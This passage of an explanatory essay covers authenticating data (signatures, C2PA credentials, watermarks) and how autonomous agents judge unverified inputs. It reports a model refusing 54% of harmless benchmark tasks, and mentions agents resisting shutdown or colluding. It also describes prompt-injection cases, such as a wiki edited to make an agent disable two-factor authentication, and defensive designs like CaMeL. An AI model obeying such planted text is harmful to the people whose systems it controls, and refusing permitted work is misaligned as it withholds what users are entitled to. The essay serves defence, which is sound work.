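Nasr and colleagues accept that most attackers are not experts with a laboratory's resources, and they describe filters as useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Most of the planted text that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web was stock wording that a filter could recognise, which supports this view.

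How much a detector hinders an attacker depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If attempts succeed independently, an attacker needs ten on average to get past a detector that catches 90%, which is a small obstacle when failed attempts have no consequences. But if each detected attempt carries a one-in-five chance of arrest, the attacker succeeds before being arrested only about 36% of the time. A detector therefore deters a hospital insider much better than an anonymous stranger sending emails. It does not deter an attacker who can obtain a copy and practise against it in private.

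### How a digital signature works

Authentication avoids having to recognise forgeries by their appearance. It begins with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number, often 256 bits long. Changing one pixel of an image gives a completely different number, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same number.

The device that created the file has a pair of mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to calculate a signature *s* from *H*(*m*). Anyone can have the public key *K*. A recipient calculates the hash of the file that arrived, *m*′, and tests whether

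Verify(*K*, *H*(*m*′), *s*) = true.

If anyone has changed the file, the hashes differ and the test fails. Calculating a new signature that passes would require the private key.

The recipient also has to know who owns the public key, because a forger can create a pair of keys and use them to give a forgery a valid signature. A certificate links the key to a named device or company. An organisation called a certificate authority issues and signs the certificate, so the recipient has to trust that authority to have checked the owner's identity.

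Unlike a detector, this test needs no examples of past attacks, and better image generators don't weaken it.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file, but it does not establish what happened before the signing. For example, a camera that signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of a doctored road sign.

The device itself may also be compromised. An intruder who steals the private key can sign anything, and one who controls the device's software can get false data signed without stealing the key. If the controllers at Natanz had signed their readings, Stuxnet's false readings would have carried valid signatures. Keeping the key in tamper-resistant hardware makes it harder to steal, but doesn't stop an intruder from changing the data before it is signed.

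A signature covers only the data its designers chose to include, so Galileo's OSNMA can't authenticate a signal's arrival time. Signed footage must include the recording time for the signature to expose a replay. For live data, the recipient can instead send the device a random number and require it in the signed reply, because an old recording could not contain that number.

### Content Credentials in 2026

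The main effort to bring signatures to ordinary media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body hosted by the Linux Foundation. Its Content Credentials are signed records that travel inside a file and can list how someone created it, what edits followed and whether AI was involved. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes three results that a checking tool can return:

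- "Valid" means that the record and the content are intact, but the signer may not be on C2PA's list of trusted signers.
- "Trusted" means that they are intact and the signer is on the list.
- "No Content Credentials found" means that the file never had a record or has lost it.

A forger could obtain a "valid" result by signing a fake with their own key, so much depends on who can get onto the trust list. According to Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up*, getting onto an interim list once took little more than emailing in a certificate. C2PA froze that list on 1 January 2026, and new signatures now count as trusted only if they come from products that have passed C2PA's conformance programme. Older content keeps its valid status under the previous rules, provided the certificate was current at the time of signing.

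Even a trusted record identifies only a file's source and history. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that C2PA does not intend its system to determine directly whether content is trustworthy.

By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed the conformance programme, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. Some cameras, including Sony's PXW-Z300 video camera, sign content when they capture it, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. Capture is the most useful point to start signing because every later change can then appear in the record.

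Few images seem to carry these records yet. The Japanese company Uravation analysed 31,734 results from its AI image checker and found C2PA data in 5.8% of cases, according to Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026). It found no record of AI generation, capture or editing in 87.3%. People chose which images to submit, so the figures may not represent images in general. The analysis also suggests that records can identify AI images that checks of appearance miss. Among images with a record of AI generation, only 39.9% scored 70 or more on appearance, the tool's threshold for probable AI images.

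### Watermarks

Taking a screenshot or exporting a file through some programs can remove a Content Credential. A watermark can survive both because it is part of the picture or sound. However, a watermark holds little data, and C2PA acknowledges that people can sometimes remove or fake it.

If fact-checkers had found no watermark in the Tehran Times picture, that would have been weak evidence that it was real, because many generators don't add one that Google's tool can read. Someone could also add a fake AI watermark to a genuine photograph of a war crime to discredit it.

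C2PA recommends combining signed records and watermarks with content fingerprints, which are numbers calculated from the picture and stored in a database. If a file has lost its signed record, software can recover the record by searching for a similar fingerprint, although the match is only approximate. Young, Vaughan and colleagues evaluated all three methods for Microsoft in *Media Integrity and Authentication*. They warned that relying on any one of them risks misleading the public, according to Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026). The warning is more convincing because Microsoft helped to develop C2PA.

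### Genuine data with no record

Most genuine data has no signature, often for innocent reasons. Old cameras can't sign images, and websites may strip records from uploaded pictures. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) reported that Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones attached C2PA data only to images edited with AI, so ordinary photographs had no record.

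Some people have good reason to remove a provenance record. Masnick (2026) describes a concern raised by the human rights group WITNESS that the record might identify a filmmaker who registers C2PA software in her own name and later wants to pass footage to reporters anonymously.

C2PA advises people to treat content with missing credentials cautiously. The right amount of caution depends on what share of genuine files have credentials. If 5.8% of genuine images and no forgeries had them, missing credentials would raise the odds of forgery by 6%. If 99% of genuine images and still no forgeries had them, the odds would rise a hundredfold.

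A hospital or power company can get much closer than the open web to having 99% of its genuine data signed, because it chooses its own equipment. But if 1% of a million genuine scans arrived unsigned, staff would have to investigate those 10,000 scans along with any forgeries.

### Which check fits which kind of tampering

Signatures protect data only after it is signed, so detecting earlier tampering requires some form of corroboration. For satellite images, datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data site, recommends combining signatures, detectors and comparisons between satellites. The table applies this approach to each point where an attacker can intervene.

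| Where the tampering happens | Check that can catch it | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| The scene, such as a doctored road sign or a heated thermometer | A different type of sensor, a nearby station or a stored map | A source the attacker hasn't also misled |
| The signal on its way to the sensor | Direction of arrival, signed messages or an independent measurement | Extra antennas, compatible receivers or a backup such as radar |
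| Inside the device, before it signs the data | A separate instrument | No shared controller or network |
| In transit between machines | An encrypted and authenticated connection, or a signature | Correct setup and certificates at both ends |
| In storage | A signature made at capture, or a repeat measurement | Software that rejects unsigned files, or a scene that hasn't changed |
| Old data presented as current | A signed time, or a random number in the signed reply | A reliable clock, or a live connection to the device |
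| A public copy of a picture | The supplier's original, a provenance record or a watermark | Access to the original, or a record that survived copying |
| A file forged from nothing | A required signature, a new measurement or a detector | Near-universal signing, access to the subject or a very low false alarm rate |
| Text planted for a language model | A check on who wrote it, a filter or a person who looks at the original | A known sender, familiar wording or time to look |

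## How an autonomous agent should treat inputs it cannot verify

Much genuine data carries no signature, so an agent that refused every input it couldn't verify would be useless. An agent instead needs a way to decide, before each action, how far to rely on an input.

An agent that receives an unverified input has four choices: act on it, check it first, take a smaller step that it can undo, or stop and ask a person. Suppose an agent that pays a company's bills receives a $500,000 invoice from a regular supplier, with a new bank account number. It could pay immediately, confirm the number with the supplier, schedule the payment for Friday so that someone can cancel it before then, or refer the invoice to the finance manager. If its only task were to file the invoice, it could do so without checking anything.

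### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that someone has tampered with the input, *d* the chance that the check catches it, *L* the loss avoided by catching it and *c* the cost of the check.

Suppose one such invoice in 10,000 is forged, and a phone call to the supplier costs $30 in staff time and exposes 90% of forgeries. If the company would lose the whole payment, the left side is

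0.0001 × 0.9 × 500,000 = 45.

The call saves $45 on average and costs $30, so it is worth making, even though 9,999 calls in 10,000 will concern genuine invoices.

The result depends heavily on *L* and *c*. If the bank could recover half of a stolen payment, *L* would be $250,000 and the call would save only $22.50. A step that the agent can undo is therefore sometimes better than a check, because it reduces the loss even if nobody recognises the forgery. The cost of false alarms belongs in *c*. If the call wrongly cast doubt on 4% of genuine invoices, and each mistake cost $500 to resolve, *c* would rise by about $20, to $50, and the call would no longer be worthwhile.

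Many checks also catch honest mistakes, such as a mistyped account number. Mistakes are usually much more common than tampering, so they can justify a check that the risk of tampering alone would not.

### When the attacker chooses the moment

The least reliable number in the rule is *p*. Past frequency is a fair guide to mistyped account numbers because typing errors don't depend on the company's defences, but attackers can study those defences and wait for a chance to get past them. With the figures above, the rule recommends a call for any invoice over about $333,000. An attacker who learned this would send invoices for $300,000, and the average of one in 10,000 would no longer apply to invoices of that size.

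Measuring *p* directly is expensive. To be 95% confident that fewer than one invoice in 10,000 is forged, the company would have to check about 30,000 random invoices and find no forgeries. At $30 per check, that would cost $900,000, and the result would reflect only past attacks.

A better approach is to calculate how rare tampering would have to be for the check to waste money. For the $500,000 invoice, the threshold is one in 15,000. Unless someone can show that forged account changes are rarer than that, the agent should make the verification call. The decision then depends mostly on the stakes, which the company knows much better than it knows *p*.

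Random checks deal with the attacker who stays just below the limit. Suppose the agent also checks a random 10% of the $300,000 invoices. Each forgery then has a 9% chance of discovery, so an attacker would succeed about ten times, and take $3 million, before the first discovery. If the agent checked half of them, the attacker would succeed about 1.2 times on average. For $3,000 invoices, checking 10% would be enough to keep the expected loss before discovery to about $30,000. The rate should therefore rise with the stakes, and the attacker must not be able to predict which inputs the agent will check. (These figures assume that the first discovery ends the fraud, which requires someone to investigate it.)

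Random checks also reveal tampering that nobody suspected. An agent that checks only suspicious invoices learns nothing about forgeries that look normal.

### What makes a second source independent

Corroboration works best when the two sources fail independently. If each source misses 10% of forgeries independently, 1% will get past both. If half of each source's misses have a shared cause, at least 5% will get past both, however different the sources look.

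| Second source | What it may share with the original | A more independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Another weather app | The same thermometer | A neighbouring weather station |
| A picture from another reseller | The same satellite operator's file | A different operator's satellite |
| The phone number on an invoice | The person who wrote the invoice | A number already on file |
| A navigation unit that GPS corrects | The false GPS signal | A ground beacon or a landmark |
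| Another copy of the model | The same input and the same weaknesses | A person who examines the original evidence |

Two feeds from one supplier may be useful against accidents, since one can keep working when the other fails, but they are poor protection against an attacker who has broken into the supplier's systems. Such an attacker can falsify every feed at once, which makes a majority vote useless.

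Checking an input with a different model is better than using another copy of the same one, but it doesn't guarantee independence. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) examines two checks for agents that operate a computer through its screen. One compares the picture of a web page with the code behind it, and the other asks a different model to confirm what the agent's model found. The researchers devised an attack on each. Against the first, someone who controls part of a page can change both its appearance and its code. Against the second, an altered picture could lead the agent's model to give a false answer that seems reasonable to the other model. The tests assumed a worst case in which the attacker knew the agent's task and could roughly predict its plan.

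An agent can test whether two sources are independent by tracing each one back to where it was measured or written and listing who could have changed it on the way. If the same person or company appears on both lists, the sources' agreement is only weak evidence that this party didn't tamper with them.

### Instructions found in data

Corroboration can help an agent decide whether a statement is true, but a command hidden in a document raises the separate question of whether its author has any right to direct the agent. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules highest, followed by instructions from the developer who built the application and then those from the user. Tool results, quoted text and images have "no authority", so a model should ignore instructions in them unless someone with authority has told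 it to follow them.

That exception is necessary because people often ask agents to follow written procedures, but it creates a risk. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an agent to apply the security procedures on a company wiki. An attacker has edited the page to include instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. OpenAI wants the agent to point out the suspicious instructions and ask for confirmation before changing anything. More generally, an agent should ask before taking a potentially harmful action when it is unclear where an instruction came from.

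OpenAI also wants the user and the agent to agree in advance on what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must pause. Within those limits, the agent should prefer steps that are easy to reverse, make backups before irreversible ones and keep a record of what it has done. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that its models did not yet fully meet these goals. It has since reported that training on conflicting instructions makes models more robust to prompt injection in tool results.

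Anthropic's approach is similar in whom it recognises but relies less on rules. Its model Claude has three "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build on its service, and users. The sender of an email that Claude happens to read is not a principal. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly sets out priorities to weigh, with few absolute prohibitions, so that Claude can handle situations that fixed rules would miss. The drawback is that this relies on the judgement of the same model the attacker is trying to mislead. Mythos 5.1's readiness to accept unverified claims of authorization is an example of that judgement failing.

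The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts less faith in training. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), NCSC technical director David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special access on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix because a model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions.

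David C recommends ordinary software controls that limit what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. One rule, which he credits to an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's data should have only that person's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no more access to company files than the stranger has. He also advises organisations to log enough to recognise an attack, possibly including the model's full input and output. Failed tool calls deserve attention because attackers usually have to refine their methods. If the remaining risk is still too high, he suggests that the task may not suit a language model.

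OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what the agent is authorised to do there. A company also has to verify whom the agent is acting for.

In the US, NIST has begun work on security guidelines for agents and has asked the public for information. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a policy organisation concerned with large-scale risks from AI, welcomed the work in its response. It wants the guidelines to account for agents that resist shutdown or collude with each other, which goes well beyond tampered inputs.

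Most of this guidance is clearer about commands than about false facts, such as a wrong account number on an invoice the user asked the agent to pay.

### Designs that limit the damage

If an attacker might mislead the model, the software around it should limit what the agent can do next. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

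| Design | How it limits the agent | What it gives up or leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | The agent can't adapt to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted data | Planted text can change the contents of an action |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can still get itself misclassified |
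| Dual model | One model plans without reading untrusted data, and another reads it without tools | The reading model can return false values |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, and other software runs it | Planted text can change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's original words before the model writes its reply | The reply may miss details that the user gave |

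Someone might ask an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. If the assistant plans its actions before it opens the calendar, planted text in a calendar entry can't make it email anyone else, but the text can still change what the boss receives.

The researchers also apply their designs to a medical chatbot that passes patients' symptoms to a doctor or a database. The safest version reduces each patient's account to a structured form with no open-ended text, so a patient has nowhere to insert a command but could still report a symptom they don't have.

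CaMeL, introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, develops the dual-model design further. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. When a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague, a planning model that sees only this request writes a short program to find the notes, summarise them and send the summary to the colleague. A separate model with no access to tools reads the notes and writes the summary. If the notes contain a command to email a stranger, the agent does not send that email, because the program has no such step.

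Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where every piece of data came from. Before each action, it can apply a security policy, such as one that blocks sending private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply to existing products. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
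- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's rule allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties: reading untrusted input, having access to private data, and sending messages without restriction. An email assistant could follow the rule by reading mail only from trusted senders, working without private data, or sending messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has approved them. If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants a person, or some other reliable check, to supervise the agent. Microsoft's Copilot had all three when researchers found the EchoLeak vulnerability.

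Meta's rule is meant to prevent the worst consequences of prompt injection, and Meta acknowledges that it doesn't cover lesser ones, such as misinformation in an agent's answer. In a hospital, however, a wrong answer can be the worst consequence. An agent that reads patients' records and scans from outside the hospital, and reports only to a doctor, satisfies the rule, but a tampered scan can still lead it to report wrongly that a tumour has gone.

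### What these designs cost

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how CaMeL affects task success in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On 112 professional tasks without any attack, giving each agent its own CaMeL protection lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

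They measured security on a different benchmark, with 949 attempted attacks on each model.

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The few attacks that got past the individual protections all exploited communication between agents. One agent treated planted text as data but included it in a request to another agent, which took the whole request as an instruction from its user. The extended version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. It lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

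Nearly all of the improvement in security was for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the two strongest models, CaMeL reduced usefulness by about 13 points on one benchmark and prevented very few attacks on the other, because few succeeded without it. If agents never faced worse attacks, the lost usefulness would outweigh the added security. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, and cite tests in which adaptive attackers succeeded against every leading model. CaMeL's protection comes from its structure, so it should also stop new kinds of planted commands.

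CaMeL's drawbacks are greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents normally look at the screen before each step, but CaMeL's planner can't see it and has to plan for every likely situation in advance. In tests by Foerster and colleagues, its plans averaged 41 function calls, compared with about five for agents that use text-based tools. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, though some smaller models did better with the design than without it.

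False data remains a problem for all these designs. An agent's plan may contain a branch such as "if the invoice is approved, pay it", and an attacker who falsifies the approval can trigger the payment without adding any command. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) confirms that trusted planning alone does not prevent this. According to *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), CaMeL without security policies only reduced the success rate of attacks that used false data from 49.1% to 25.0%. The same paper reports that strict policies stopped all of these attacks but are hard to write completely for real systems.

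A company can use these designs to stop a forged invoice from making an agent email its customer list to a stranger, but it still has to confirm the account number to avoid paying the invoice.

### Too many checks

People who receive too many requests for approval start approving them by habit. OpenAI's *Model Spec* warns about this, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe tired or overloaded reviewers approving unsafe actions as a safety risk in itself.

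Repeated reviewing can make reviewers careless, which lowers *d*, the chance that a check catches tampering. If the finance manager came to catch only half of forged invoices, reviewing the $500,000 invoice would save $25 on average, less than the $30 it cost. Adding reviews of small invoices can therefore make the review of a large one cost more than it saves.

An agent should ask a person only when that person can contribute something to the decision, and let software handle routine comparisons. It should also ask specific questions, because a manager who is asked "Does this account number match the one in the signed contract?" has to look at the evidence, while one who is asked "Approve payment?" may start approving by reflex.

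Models can also be too cautious on their own. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks (54%) in their security benchmark, and they suspect that it associated the test environment with attacks. This is hard to reconcile with their report that the model completed 69% of the same tasks without CaMeL. Some refusals may have been temporary or occurred only in other versions of the test. Either way, a business would probably switch off a safeguard that blocked close to half of its legitimate work.

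### Deliberate halts and harmful delays

Attackers can also exploit an agent's caution to stop it from working, as protesters did to robotaxis with traffic cones. Someone could disrupt a company without stealing anything by sending its payment agent dozens of suspicious invoices, if each one made the agent stop all payments.

An agent should limit how much of its work one doubtful input can stop. If it processes payments, for example, it should hold a suspicious payment and continue with the others. It should also have a quick, independent way to resolve the doubt, so that a false alarm delays the payment by minutes rather than days. A self-driving car can't set aside a doubtful obstacle in this way, because if the obstacle is real, the car will hit it.

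Delay can itself do harm. If waiting for the result of a check costs *w*, the check is worthwhile only when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + *w*.

The call about the $500,000 invoice was worth only $15 more than it cost, so a $20 late-payment fee would make it a bad idea. For a patient, the harm from waiting, *w*, may matter far more than the cost of the check. If an unsigned scan shows bleeding in the brain, a doctor can't wait an hour for another clinic to find its own copy. The hospital should prepare for treatment while someone checks the scan, and examining the patient may show sooner whether the scan is right.

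A car at 60 km/h travels about 17 metres a second, which leaves no time to ask a person about a doubtful input. It can slow down while its sensors take more readings, which is a smaller and mostly reversible step. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and suddenly shutting down an industrial process can be dangerous. Designers therefore have to choose a fallback state for each system, the least harmful condition it can enter when its inputs may be unreliable. OpenAI tells its models to default to inaction when two of its highest-level rules conflict, which is sensible for an assistant that drafts emails but not always safest for a machine that is already moving.

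### One unsigned scan

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to compare lung scans and manage follow-up appointments. In March, the hospital's own signed scan of a patient showed a 9 mm nodule, and a doctor ordered another scan for June. A clinic near the patient's home does the second scan and sends an unsigned file that shows clear lungs. If the agent acted on the clinic's scan, it would cancel the patient's specialist appointment.

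When an unsigned scan arrives from a clinic, the agent saves an untouched copy of the file and records its hash, the arrival time and the machine that sent it. It treats any text in the file as data, not instructions, so a note saying that the patient needs no follow-up cannot make it cancel one. It also checks whether the clinic normally signs its scans. This clinic never has, so the missing signature is weak evidence of tampering. If the clinic had signed its last 500 scans, the agent would need to alert the security team at once.

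The conflict with the March scan is more important. A nodule caused by an infection can disappear in three months. The file could also be incomplete or belong to someone else, or an attacker could have removed the nodule. A forgery detector would not show which explanation is right, because removals are hard to detect and a negative result would not show whose lungs these are.

The agent takes the reversible step first and leaves the appointment in place. The rule David C recommends would also have prevented it from cancelling the appointment, because the agent would have only the clinic's privileges while reading the clinic's file, and the clinic can't change the hospital's appointments.

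The agent then asks the clinic for the hash of the copy still stored on the scanner, using contact details the hospital already had rather than those in the file. A copy from the clinic's archive would be less useful, because an intruder there could have altered the scan before the clinic sent it. If the hashes differed, the hospital's security team would need to examine other files that came by the same route. If the clinic didn't reply before the appointment, a doctor could order a new scan at the hospital.

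Meanwhile, the agent sends both scans to a radiologist. It explains that the June scan is unsigned, as is normal for the clinic, that the nodule is missing, and that the clinic has not yet confirmed the file. It doesn't call the scan a probable forgery, because it has no good evidence for that. It asks whether the two scans show the same person, a question the radiologist can answer only by comparing them.

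The hospital tells the patient that the result will take another day because staff are confirming the clinic's file, and that the appointment still stands. It doesn't tell the patient that the nodule has gone, or that someone may have tampered with the scan.

The clinic's hash matches, so the file has not changed since it left the scanner. But the radiologist sees a healed rib fracture in the March scan that is missing from the June scan. The clinic checks its schedule and finds that staff entered two patients under each other's names that morning. When the correct scan arrives, the nodule measures 11 mm, and the radiologist confirms that the patient should see the specialist.

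The agent adds the clinic's explanation, the radiologist's decision and the hash of the correct scan to its record, and keeps the original file. The hospital then tells the patient about the mix-up, and the clinic calls the other patient, whose record has shown someone else's nodule since that morning.
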